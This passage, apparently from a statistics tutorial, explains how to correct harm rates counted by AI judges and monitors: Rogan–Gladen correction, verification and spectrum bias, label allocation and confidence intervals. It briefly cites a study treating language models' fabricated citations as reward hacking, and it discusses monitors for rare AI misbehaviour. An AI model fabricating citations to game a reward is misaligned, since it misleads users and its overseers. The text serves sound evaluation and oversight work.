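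In their other example, 83 of 1,000 outputs (8.3%) are violations. The judge with the higher J (0.61) flags 19.6% of outputs, and the other (0.49) flags 11.6%. After correction, both rates have a standard error of about 2 points. A developer publishing the raw rate would do better with the lower-J judge, and one correcting it could use either. Choosing by J is safe when the gap is as wide as between A and B. When two judges' J values are close and failures are rare, the developer should compare the standard errors, and the judge with fewer false alarms will often have the smaller one.

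Collot and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it compares, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

### What kappa is good for

Kappa is still useful when there is no gold standard. Shankar and Bangdiwala use "validity" for agreement between a rater and a gold standard, and "reliability" for agreement between two raters without one. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* makes the same distinction. For example, a developer might ask two people to label the same 200 outputs to learn whether they apply the rubric in the same way. Neither person's labels are the gold standard, so there is no sensitivity to estimate, and kappa is a reasonable measure of their consistency.

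Agreement between human annotators is worth measuring before anyone evaluates a judge, because the annotators supply the reference labels. If two annotators often disagree about what counts as harmful, the judge's Se and Sp will depend on whose labels the developer uses. Good agreement does not prove that the labels are right, since both annotators may misread the rubric in the same way. When harm is rare, two annotators can agree on 98% of outputs but almost never on which ones are harmful. Their low kappa is then a fair warning, because they have not shown that they can recognise harm. For this reason, Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each category. Agreement among the vets in their study was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

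Kappa can sometimes be informative about validity. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* relates it to how much classification errors weaken a measured association, such as one between an exposure and a disease, and concludes that under certain circumstances kappa can indicate how unbiased that association is. This conclusion does not carry over to a failure rate, because a rate is not an association and the direction of the errors affects it.

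### What to report

A developer who publishes a judge's count should also report the judge's sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and J, each with a confidence interval and the number of labelled outputs used to estimate it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting all three with confidence intervals, along with the size of the calibration set. For the two judges above, the report would look like this, with 95% intervals (Wilson's method for Se and Sp, Newcombe's for J).

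| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.70 (70 of 100), 0.60 to 0.78 | 1.00 (100 of 100), 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.967 (870 of 900), 0.953 to 0.977 | 0.944 (850 of 900), 0.928 to 0.958 |
| J | 0.67, 0.57 to 0.75 | 0.94, 0.90 to 0.96 |

The counts for each class matter more than the total. If a judge is validated on 1,000 outputs and 1.3% of them are harmful, its sensitivity is estimated from only 13 outputs. A judge that caught 10 of the 13 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.92. Reporting the judge's correct and incorrect verdicts for each class also lets a reader calculate agreement, kappa, net bias and other measures.

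Where a paper gives only agreement and kappa, a reader who also knows θ, the share of failures in the labelled set, can often calculate the judge's Se and Sp. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ), and the judge's flag rate is then (1 − θ − Pe) / (1 − 2θ). For judge B, the rounded agreement of 95% and kappa of 0.77 give a flag rate of 14.7%, close to the actual 15%. The flag rate, the agreement and θ together determine the shares of misses and false alarms, which give Se and Sp. The method is unreliable when close to half of the labelled outputs are failures, because the formula for the flag rate then divides by almost zero.

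## Choosing the outputs that experts label

Expert labels take a long time to produce. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of research papers, about nine and a half minutes each. A developer who needs such experts can probably collect hundreds of labels rather than tens of thousands, and has to choose which outputs the experts label. That choice determines which of the judge's accuracy figures the developer can estimate directly from the labels.

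### Three ways to draw a validation sample

The developer can label a random sample of the outputs the judge is evaluating. Apart from chance differences, the sample has the same mix of outputs as the full set, so it gives direct estimates of sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. The share of harmful outputs in the sample also estimates the true rate without using the judge's verdicts. But in the running example, a random sample of 800 would include only about 10 harmful outputs. Finding 50 would take about 3,850 labels, or roughly 600 hours at the scientists' pace.

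A developer with a bank of known cases can instead stratify by true class, taking fixed numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Epidemiologists call this a case-control or two-gate design. It gives Se and Sp directly, but not the predictive values, because the developer chose the proportion of harmful outputs. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, explain that they used this design to evaluate hearing screening at school entry because the condition was so rare. They add that researchers generally advise against it after a test's first evaluation.

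The developer can also stratify by the judge's verdict, labelling some outputs that the judge flagged and some that it passed. This gives the predictive values directly, but estimating Se and Sp takes a further step.

| Sample | Direct estimates | 800 labels in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Se, Sp, predictive values, true rate | About 10 harmful, 790 harmless |
| Stratified by true class | Se, Sp | Whatever split the developer chooses |
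| Stratified by verdict (400 flagged, 400 passed) | Predictive values | About 105 harmful, 695 harmless |

### Verification bias

Stratifying by verdict can capture most of the harmful outputs, because most of them are flagged, but the sample may include very few that the judge missed. Suppose experts label all 400 flagged outputs and a random 400 of the 9,600 that the judge passed. They find 104 harmful outputs among the flagged ones. The judge missed 26 harmful outputs, so the sample of passed outputs contains 1.08 of them on average.

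| | Harmful | Harmless | Labelled | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 104 | 296 | 400 | 400 |
| Judge passes | 1 | 399 | 400 | 9,600 |

If the developer computes sensitivity and specificity directly from the labelled outputs, the estimates are 99% (104/105) for sensitivity and 57% (399/695) for specificity. The true values are 80% and 97%. With the estimated values, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a harm rate of about −68%.

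Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the reference test, as when doctors send mainly the patients with a positive scan for a biopsy. In the extreme case, experts label only the outputs that the judge flagged. Its sensitivity then looks perfect because it flagged every harmful output in the sample, and its specificity looks like zero because it also flagged every harmless one. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review found verification bias in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies in major medical journals.

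Begg and Greenes published the usual remedy in 1983. Each label on a passed output represents 9,600/400 = 24 outputs, so the developer multiplies the bottom row by 24. The one missed harm becomes 24 and the 399 correct passes become 9,576. Sensitivity is then 104/128, or 81%, and specificity is 9,576/9,872, or 97%. With the average of 1.08 missed harms in place of 1, sensitivity comes out at exactly 80%. In general, if the judge flags F outputs and passes U, and PPV and NPV are the positive and negative predictive values among the labelled outputs,

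Se = F · PPV / [F · PPV + U · (1 − NPV)]

Sp = U · NPV / [U · NPV + F · (1 − PPV)]

De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, state that this method assumes cases with the same verdict are chosen for verification at random. The predictive values are then unbiased, and the formulas convert them into sensitivity and specificity. A developer who picks passed outputs because users complained about them breaks the assumption. If 5 of 400 such outputs were harmful, the formula would scale them up to 120 missed harms and estimate the sensitivity at 46%. When the verdicts of several judges determine which outputs go to the experts, the developer has to weight the labels within each combination of verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three tests in this way.

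De Groot and colleagues also warn against using different reference tests for positive and negative results. In a study of a quick test for elbow fractures, patients with a positive result were due to have an X-ray, while those with a negative result got a follow-up call after 7 to 10 days. Some of the patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these cases to estimate accuracy against X-rays alone, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% the test was supposed to reach. A developer who sends flagged outputs to experts and passed ones to cheaper annotators would have the same problem.

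Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity depends on a few missed harms. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) uses a hypothetical screening study of 500 patients. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy. If the biopsies find two cancers, the corrected sensitivity is 77%. If they find one, it is 87%, and if they find none, it is 100%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Bootstrap intervals don't capture this uncertainty in such a study, because they come from resampling the data, and no resample can contain a missed case if the data have none.

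The same thing happens in the running example. The table below shows how many missed harms the experts might find among the 400 passed outputs, and what the developer would conclude. The last column applies the estimates to a new batch in which the judge flags 10% of outputs. If the judge's error rates have not changed, the true harm rate in that batch is 9.1%.

| Missed harms found | Chance | Estimated Se | Corrected rate on the new batch |
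|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 37% | 81% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 68% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 7% | 59% | 12.5% |

The experts would have to label about 3,700 passed outputs to find ten missed harms. But specificity is 97.0% in every row, because the experts have checked every flag and so counted every false alarm. Labelling all the flags is therefore an efficient way to measure specificity, if the developer also knows how many outputs the judge passed.

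Verification bias can also get into a bank of known cases. Harmful outputs are scarce, so a developer may fill the bank with ones that the judge flagged in the past, and the judge's sensitivity will then appear close to 100%. Harmful outputs from user reports, or from people paid to attack the model, avoid this bias, but they may be easier or harder to recognise than harm in ordinary traffic.

### Easy cases and synthetic cases

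A judge's sensitivity is an average over the harmful outputs used to measure it. Suppose two thirds of the harmful outputs in the running example are blatant and the judge catches 95% of them, while the rest are subtle and it catches half. Its sensitivity is then 80%. If experts labeled only blatant cases, the estimate would be 95%. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias or, because the estimate is valid for blatant harm, a spectrum effect.

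Harmless outputs also vary in how hard they are to judge. A bank of easy ones might give a specificity of 0.99 when the judge's specificity on real traffic is 0.97. When harm is rare, overestimating specificity distorts the corrected rate much more than overestimating sensitivity. In the running example, using a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.80 lowers the corrected rate from 1.3% to 1.1%, whereas using a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.97 raises it from 1.3% to 3.8%, which is almost the raw rate.

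*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews some of the clearest evidence for spectrum effects, a laboratory study of police examiners who identify drug users. For every drug given at different doses, the examiners were worse at recognising people on the lower dose. The study highlighted accuracy figures from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence, because the studies differ in other ways too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher (presumably a ratio of odds) in studies of patients with symptoms than in the comparison studies. The effect isn't always large. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that leaving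 out four studies with separately recruited controls did not materially change the test's pooled accuracy.

Developers often test AI judges on failures they construct themselves. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a judge that checks simulated responses to software tool calls. Its test cases included deliberately mismatched pairs of calls and responses. The judge was right on 97% of the 698 cases, 200 of which people inspected. A mismatched response is probably easier to catch than one with a single wrong field, so the judge may be less accurate on the simulator's real mistakes.

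Synthetic cases can also make a judge look worse than it is. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a test set in which a language model wrote a wrong answer to go with each correct one. One judge's accuracy at picking the correct answer appeared to fall by 32 points between languages. The drop was not real, yet it persisted when the set grew from 50 items to 500, because adding items from the same source doesn't reveal a fault in how they were made. Ballı points out that when wrong answers come from fixed edits to correct ones, a simple text comparison can check every item, and proposes a validation protocol for test sets that have no such check. Items that pass the text comparison may still not resemble real failures.

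*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports two validations of a system that uses an automatic verifier and then an AI judge to decide whether citations written by language models are real. On 50 citations from a pilot, the system agreed with Naboulsi's own labels 96% of the time, but 88% of those citations were real, so calling every citation real would have been 88% accurate. Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations from the main study, drawn from four strata and weighted to represent the whole study. On these, the system was 71.9% accurate, and calling every citation real would have been 54.6% accurate.

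Naboulsi warns against reading this as a decline, because the citations came from different models and the second round of labelling was stricter. In that round Naboulsi no longer saw the system's evidence, which might have swayed the earlier labels. The change in mix accounts for part of the gap. Even if both errors in the pilot were missed fabrications, the same error rates would give about 85% on the second mix. Some of the other errors were the verifier's, since only 12 of the 20 sampled citations that it had accepted without consulting the judge were correct. The rest could be due to harder cases, stricter labels or chance, as the pilot contained only six fabrications. The comparison can't isolate a spectrum effect, but it does show that a good score on a small, convenient sample is a poor guide to accuracy on the outputs that a developer wants to count.

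When harm is rare, the best protection is to draw the harmless outputs from real traffic. Almost every output there is harmless, so labelling a few hundred at random gives an estimate of specificity that reflects how hard ordinary outputs are to judge. The bank then has to supply only the harmful cases. When a known factor such as response length affects difficulty, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long responses, correcting the rate within each group and then combining the results. Few developers will have enough harmful labels in each group to do this.

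### Dividing the labels between the two classes

A developer with a bank of known cases can choose how many of each class to use. Let m1 be the number of labelled harmful outputs and m0 the number of labelled harmless ones (m and r in the earlier formula for the variance of the corrected rate). Leaving out the division by J², the part of the variance that depends on the labels is

(1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp) / m0 + θ² · Se(1 − Se) / m1

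Exchanging one harmless label for a harmful one increases the left-hand term by about (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp) / m0² and reduces the right-hand term by about θ² · Se(1 − Se) / m1². At the best split the two changes are equal, otherwise a further exchange would help. Setting them equal gives

m0 / m1 = (1 − θ)√(Sp(1 − Sp)) / (θ√(Se(1 − Se)))

For the running example, this means labeling about 32 harmless outputs for each harmful one. Harmless outputs need many more labels because specificity affects 98.7% of the outputs and sensitivity only 1.3%.

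The formula needs θ, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Lee and colleagues use the judge's flag rate p instead, and they assume that Se and Sp are close to 1. With harm as the positive class, their rule, which approximately minimises the length of the confidence interval, becomes

m0 / m1 ≈ ((1 − p) / p) · √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se))

and gives about 9 harmless labels for each harmful one.

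Most of the gap comes from using p in place of θ. The odds that an output is harmless are 76 to 1, but the odds that the judge passes it are only 24 to 1, because most flags are false alarms. As harm gets rarer, θ approaches zero, but p can't fall below the false-alarm rate of 3%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the best ratio is 426 to 1, while the rule gives 12 to 1, about the highest it can give with this judge. At a true rate of 13%, where p and θ are equal, the best ratio is 2.9 to 1 and the rule gives 2.6 to 1. The small remaining difference comes from assuming that Se and Sp are near 1.

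The developer doesn't know Se and Sp in practice, so Lee and colleagues' algorithm begins with a pilot of, say, 10 labels per class. The developer adds one correct verdict and one error to each class's results, so that a perfect pilot doesn't imply an error rate of zero. The developer then puts the resulting error rates and p into the rule and allocates the rest of the budget accordingly, keeping at least the pilot's number of labels in each class. With 10 labels per class, the estimated false-alarm rate can't fall below 1 in 12, or 8.3%. If the judge in the running example caught 8 of the 10 harmful outputs and passed all 10 harmless ones, the algorithm would choose 14 harmless labels per harmful one, which happens to be nearer the best ratio. Replacing p with a corrected rate from the pilot wouldn't work, because that rate would be negative.

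The difference between 32 and 9 matters less than it seems. This table gives the standard error of the corrected rate, in percentage points, for 1,000 labels and 10,000 judge verdicts.

| Harmful / harmless labels | True rate 1.3% | True rate 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 970 (best for 1.3%) | 0.76 | 1.45 |
| 97 / 903 (Lee and colleagues' rule) | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| 500 / 500 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

At a true rate of 1.3%, the rule is almost as good as the best split. The rule is much better if the developer later uses the same labels for a model that fails 13% of the time, because the split that was best at 1.3% has only 30 harmful outputs, too few to measure sensitivity well. A developer who expects to reuse the labels should therefore include more harmful outputs than the formula recommends for a rare harm.

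Reuse is also the main reason to build a bank. In the running example, the best split of 800 labels gives a corrected rate with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Labelling 800 random outputs and ignoring the judge would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points, and labelling 400 flagged and 400 passed outputs, then scaling up as in Begg and Greenes's method, would reduce it to under 0.3. Lee and colleagues found a similar disadvantage on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. For each of the seven judges they tried, human labels alone would have given a more precise win rate than the same number of labels used to correct the judge. But labels on random or flagged outputs measure the rate for one batch, while a developer can use a bank for every later model, as long as the judge's Se and Sp are the same on that model's outputs.

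## Confidence intervals when the judge's accuracy is itself estimated

Once experts have labelled the validation sample, the developer can correct the judge's count, but must also show how precise the corrected rate is. The usual way is to report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage of samples in which the method actually captures it is called its coverage, and several common methods have coverage below 95% when harm is rare.

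A corrected rate combines the flag rate p, estimated from the judge's verdicts, with Sp, estimated from items labeled harmless, and Se, estimated from items labeled harmful. A confidence interval that accounts only for error in p is usually much too narrow.

### What each estimate adds to the error

The variance formula used in earlier sections comes from the delta method, which treats a small error in each estimate as shifting the result in proportion. Lee and colleagues give the derivation for AI judges. The slopes of the Rogan–Gladen formula are

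- 1/J for the flag rate,
- (1 − θ)/J for specificity,
- −θ/J for sensitivity.

In the running example, overestimating specificity by one percentage point raises the corrected rate by 1.28 points, while overestimating sensitivity by one point lowers it by only 0.02. The three estimates come from separate samples, so their errors are independent and the variances add up, each multiplied by its squared slope. The variance of a proportion x from k cases is x(1 − x)/k. With m0 harmless and m1 harmful labels, this gives

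Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

Suppose the developer in the running example has 200 items labeled harmless, of which the judge wrongly flagged 6, and 100 labeled harmful, of which it caught 80. The table shows the standard error that each source of uncertainty would produce alone.

| Source of error | Sample | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
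| Flag rate | 10,000 verdicts | 0.25 points |
| Specificity | 200 harmless labels | 1.55 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 harmful labels | 0.07 points |
| All three | | 1.57 points |

Uncertainty in the estimated specificity accounts for 97% of the variance of the corrected rate. The raw rate has an interval of 3.6% to 4.4%, which doesn't contain the true rate of 1.3%. If the developer corrects the rate but treats Se and Sp as known, the interval is 0.8% to 1.8%. If the developer includes the uncertainty in the raw rate, Se and Sp, the interval is −1.8% to 4.4%, which would be reported as 0% to 4.4%. The model's harm rate could therefore be zero or as high as the judge's raw rate.

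Running the judge on more outputs would hardly help, because the standard error would still be about 1.55 points with a million verdicts. More labels on harmful outputs wouldn't help either. To reduce the standard error to half a point, the developer needs about 2,650 labels on harmless outputs, which would take about 420 hours at the pace of the scientists in the AI-reviewer study. The interval would then be roughly 0.3% to 2.3%.

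### Why the delta interval fails near zero

The delta interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is reliable only if the estimate is roughly normally distributed and its estimated standard error is about right. Neither is true when the judge makes only a few errors in the validation sample.

The developer has to estimate the corrected rate and its standard error from the same labels. If the judge happens to raise too few false alarms on those labels, the estimated specificity and the corrected rate are both too high. Sp(1 − Sp) is then too small, so the interval is also too short. In the running example, the judge would raise about six false alarms on average on the 200 harmless labels. If it raises two, the corrected rate is 3.8% and the interval is 2.0% to 5.6%, which excludes the true rate of 1.3%.

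Suppose the estimates of p and Se are exactly right and only the number of false alarms varies. The delta interval then lies wholly above the true rate whenever there are two or fewer false alarms, which happens in about 6% of samples, and wholly below it only when there are 14 or more, which happens in about 0.3%. A 95% interval should miss about 2.5% of the time on each side. Most of the misses here would lead the developer to report too much harm with too much confidence.

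DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, measured the same failure by simulating a well-known survey. In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,300 people in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. They estimated the test's accuracy from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, of which 2 tested positive, and 122 samples from confirmed patients, of which 103 tested positive. The corrected rate was 1.2%. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated 100,000 surveys with these sample sizes and error rates, and calculated how often each nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

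| Method | Interval for the survey | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.3% to 2.2% | 90.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.1% | 89.5% |
| Adjusted (BCa) bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.0% | 89.5% |
| Projection | 0.1% to 2.8% | 100% |

Bendavid and colleagues used the delta method in their first draft and the percentile bootstrap in the second, which didn't solve the problem. DiCiccio and colleagues found that coverage drops sharply as the flag rate or the number of known-negative samples falls. A developer measuring a rare harm with a few hundred examples labeled harmless is in the same position. Projection is instead too conservative. It computes a separate interval for each of the three proportions, at a confidence level high enough for all three to hold at once, and takes the lowest and highest corrected rates that these intervals allow. This guarantees coverage, but the resulting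 intervals are about 45% longer than the delta method's.

### Why it fails at low J

The correction divides by an estimate of J. The delta method treats the corrected rate as a straight-line function of J, which works only if the error in the estimate is small compared with J, so the method can be unreliable when J is low.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* estimated how often people in Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to another model, using AI judges and a random 10% of the human votes as the validation sample. For one pair of models, the judge GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.50, with "people preferred Claude" as the positive class, so J was 0.14. The validation sample for that pair had only about 49 votes. If those were the true rates, the standard error of J would also be about 0.14, and roughly one validation sample in six would give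 a negative J.

The paper's Rogan–Gladen intervals for the Arena data had a nominal level of 90% but covered the true rate 100% of the time, because they were between 76 and 96 points wide. Intervals that wide are of almost no use to the reader. In the paper's simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times wider than those of the most efficient estimators, which use the validation labels differently. The labels contain too little information about J for another interval formula to fix this, so the developer needs a better judge, more labels or a different estimator.

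That paper also computes its intervals on the logit (log-odds) scale, so that they can't go below 0% or above 100%. This is reasonable for the rates in its simulations, which are between 10% and 90%, but not for rare harms. In the running example, the logit interval would run from 0.1% to 12.6%. This interval excludes zero even though the data don't rule out a harmless model, and its upper limit is three times the share of outputs that the judge flagged. If the corrected rate is negative, the logit is undefined.

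### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

Lang and Reiczigel (2014) proposed an interval that is almost as easy to compute as the delta interval and much more reliable. Lee and colleagues use it for AI judges. The interval adapts a standard fix for a single proportion, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data so that an observed error rate of zero no longer gives a standard error of zero. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 in the steps below.

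1. Add z²/2 (about 1.92) flags and as many passes to the judge's verdicts: n′ = n + z² and p′ = (np + z²/2)/n′.
2. Add one correct verdict and one error to each class of validation labels: Sp′ = (m0 · Sp + 1)/(m0 + 2) and Se′ = (m1 · Se + 1)/(m1 + 2).
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to p′, Se′ and Sp′ to get θ′.
4. Shift the centre by d = 2z² · [θ′ · Se′(1 − Se′)/(m1 + 2) − (1 − θ′) · Sp′(1 − Sp′)/(m0 + 2)].
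5. Compute the standard error from the variance formula, with the adjusted values and sample sizes. The interval is θ′ + d ± z standard errors, cut off at 0% and 100%.

In the running example, p′ is 4.02%, Sp′ is 195/202 (96.5%), and Se′ is 81/102 (79.4%). These give a θ′ of 0.73%, a shift of −0.12 points and a standard error of 1.70 points. The interval is −2.7% to 3.9%, reported as 0% to 3.9%. Only the interval uses the adjusted values. The published estimate is still 1.3%, calculated from the unadjusted values, as in Lee and colleagues' code.

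The imaginary false alarm matters most when there are few real ones. If the judge raises two false alarms on the 200 harmless labels, the Lang–Reiczigel interval is 1.1% to 5.4%, which contains the true rate. With p and Se again held at their true values, the interval misses the true rate when there is at most one false alarm (1.6% of samples) or at least 12 (1.8%). It misses less often than the delta interval, and its misses are split almost evenly between the two sides.

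Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 labels, half from each class. The judge, taken from their earlier example, had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. They varied the true rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five points and ran 10,000 simulations for each. Coverage stayed close to 95% throughout, while the interval around the raw rate had almost no coverage except at a few true rates. But the corrected interval can be wide. With this judge, these sample sizes and a true failure rate of 10%, the variance formula gives an interval of roughly 0% to 20%.

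They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, estimating the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they used a random tenth of the human votes as the validation sample and the rest as the test set. Coverage was between 95% and 99%, and average interval widths ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points. With only 100 trials, the coverage figures are uncertain by a few points.

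Neither test resembles measuring a rare harm. The Arena win rates ran from 21% to 85%, and the simulated judge made so many errors that every class of labels was likely to contain at least one. *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis* (Hársfalvi, 2025), a thesis supervised by Reiczigel, gives better evidence for low rates. Hársfalvi simulated 5,625 combinations of sample sizes, error rates and true rates, with true rates as low as 0.5% and specificities up to 1. The Lang–Reiczigel interval reached 95% coverage in 82% of the combinations and fell below 94% in only 12 of them.

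The Lang–Reiczigel method can still produce very long intervals when the validation sample is small and contains no errors. Hársfalvi describes a survey of 2,971 house finches, 51 of which (1.7%) tested positive for a parasite. In validation, the test had been right on 32 of 33 infected birds and all 20 uninfected ones. The interval for the true rate is 0% to 5.3%. But a true rate of 5.3% would mean that the test caught only about a third of the infected birds in the survey, which is hard to believe when it caught 32 of 33 in validation. The method's adjustment turns a specificity of 20/20 into 21/22, which implies a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, more than twice the rate of positive tests.

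### Test inversion

Test inversion avoids the normal approximation, or at least relies on it less. The developer tests each possible true rate by checking whether the data would be surprising if that rate were correct. The interval consists of the rates that the test doesn't reject.

Testing a candidate rate is simple for a single proportion, but here a given true rate is compatible with many combinations of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). A flag rate of 4% could come from a harmless model and a judge with an Sp of 0.96, or from a model with a harm rate of 5% and a judge with an Se of 0.80 that never raises false alarms. DiCiccio and colleagues compare two methods. The first estimates the most plausible Se and Sp for each candidate rate and tests the rate with those values. In their simulations, its intervals had coverage close to 95%, occasionally a little below, and missed the true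 rate about equally often on each side. The second keeps a candidate rate if any plausible Se and Sp would make the data unsurprising. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it gives longer intervals and takes more computation.

Hársfalvi's profile-likelihood interval belongs to the first kind. For each candidate rate, the method finds the Se and Sp that make the flag count and both validation counts most likely. The interval includes the rate if twice the difference between the resulting log-likelihood and the highest log-likelihood at any rate is less than 3.84. In the running example, the interval is about 0% to 3.7%. For the finches it is 0% to 2.3%, less than half the length of the Lang–Reiczigel interval. The reduction in length is largest at low rates. With 1,000 verdicts, 100 labels per class, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, the profile-likelihood interval was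 19% shorter on average at a true rate of 0.5%, but only 3% shorter at 10%.

The method's coverage could at first fall below 90% when Se and Sp were above 0.995, mostly in samples where one of the counts was zero or at its maximum. Hársfalvi corrected this with a rule of thumb. If the judge flags nothing, for instance, he also computes the interval for one flag and averages the two upper limits. With the fix, coverage was below 94% in 27 of the 5,625 combinations. Monitors for rare misbehaviour need specificities above 0.995, so developers who use the method should check that their software includes the fix.

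Some software offers "exact" limits that treat the judge's sensitivity and specificity as known. According to Hársfalvi, Reiczigel and colleagues published the first such limits in 2010. The limits come from inverting a test on the flag count alone, so they account exactly for sampling error in the judge's verdicts but not for uncertainty about its accuracy. Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, uses them in an online calculator and warns that they assume Se and Sp are known exactly. In the running example, they would give about 0.8% to 1.8%, the same as the interval that treats Se and Sp as known. They are useful when a developer has few verdicts and a judge validated on many thousands of labels, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

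*Exact* can also mean methods that account for all three samples. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (2020) proposes one and compares it with several alternatives. At a true rate of 10%, most of the methods produced intervals with adequate coverage. At 0.4%, only the exact method and a hybrid bootstrap did.

### Bootstrapping both samples

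The bootstrap computes the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The developer draws 10,000 verdicts with replacement from the judge's 10,000, draws a new validation sample from the old one in the same way, and recomputes the corrected rate. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected rates give the interval, which in the running example is about 0% to 4.0%. The developer must resample both sets, because resampling only the verdicts gives the short interval again. The resampling should also follow the original design, so if the developer chose 200 harmless and 100 harmful outputs for validation, each validation resample should have the same numbers.

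For a single rate with plenty of errors in each class, the bootstrap has no real advantage over the Lang–Reiczigel interval, and at low rates its coverage is worse. It is useful when the published figure is calculated in several steps that no standard formula covers, such as scaling up verdict-stratified labels by Begg and Greenes's method and then correcting a new batch. The standard formulas also don't cover weighted results from developers who sample some kinds of traffic more heavily than others. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) develops intervals for weighted surveys and tests them in simulations with 300 labels for specificity and 60 for sensitivity.

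The bootstrap fails when the validation sample contains no false positives or no false negatives. If OpenAI's monitor flagged none of 1,000 labelled harmless turns, as in the earlier example, every resample would have a specificity of exactly 1, and the interval would not account for the possibility that some of Astra's flags are false alarms.

A common remedy is to draw Se and Sp from Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a proportion. Ausvet's *Simulated true prevalence estimates from survey testing with an imperfect test* uses Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) for a test that was right on x of n cases, which amounts to a simple Bayesian analysis with a flat prior. With this distribution, the monitor's false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%, nearly five times the rate at which it flagged Astra's turns. OpenAI would need about 4,800 harmless turns without a false flag to rule out,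 with 95% confidence, that every flag was a false alarm. A developer who has only a published estimate and its interval can fit a Beta distribution to them and draw from that, as the Bristol Vaccine Centre does for a test called BinaxNOW. A fuller Bayesian analysis is possible when labels are very scarce.

Ravikumar's film recommendations show how wide these distributions can be. His judge caught all three hallucinated films and wrongly flagged one of 40 real ones. The Beta distributions put its sensitivity between 40% and 99% and its false-alarm rate between 0.6% and 12.9%. The highest raw rate among his four models was 2.7%, so false alarms could explain all the flags. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because Ravikumar's labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. He says this biases the labels towards the verdict, and neither the bootstrap nor Beta draws can detect that bias.

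### Outputs that come in clusters

All the formulas so far treat outputs as independent, but outputs often aren't. A developer may collect ten responses to each prompt, or several turns from each conversation, and the judge will tend to give similar verdicts within a group. If all ten responses to a prompt got the same verdict, 10,000 outputs would give only as much information about the flag rate as 1,000 independent ones. In the running example, this would raise the standard error of the corrected rate only from 1.57 to 1.74 points, because sampling error in the flag rate contributes so little to it. Clustering among the harmless labels would increase the standard error far more. If the 200 labels came from 20 prompts and the judge treated all ten responses to a prompt alike, it would be almost 5 points.

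A cluster bootstrap handles this by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used one for its comparisons of reviewers' criticisms. The 65,704 pairs that GPT-5.4 judged as similar or dissimilar came from only 82 papers, and pairs from the same paper share the same reviewers and often the same flaws. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers

1. drew 82 papers with replacement,
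2. pooled the pairs of the relevant type from those papers to get a new raw share of similar pairs,
3. drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the validation results (61 of 70 and 91 of 94),
4. applied the Rogan–Gladen correction.

They then took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles and set negative rates to zero. This truncation biases an average (see the section on the correction), but its only effect on percentiles is to raise negative ones to zero.

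| Pairs of criticisms from | Number of pairs | Raw share similar | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 19,901 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
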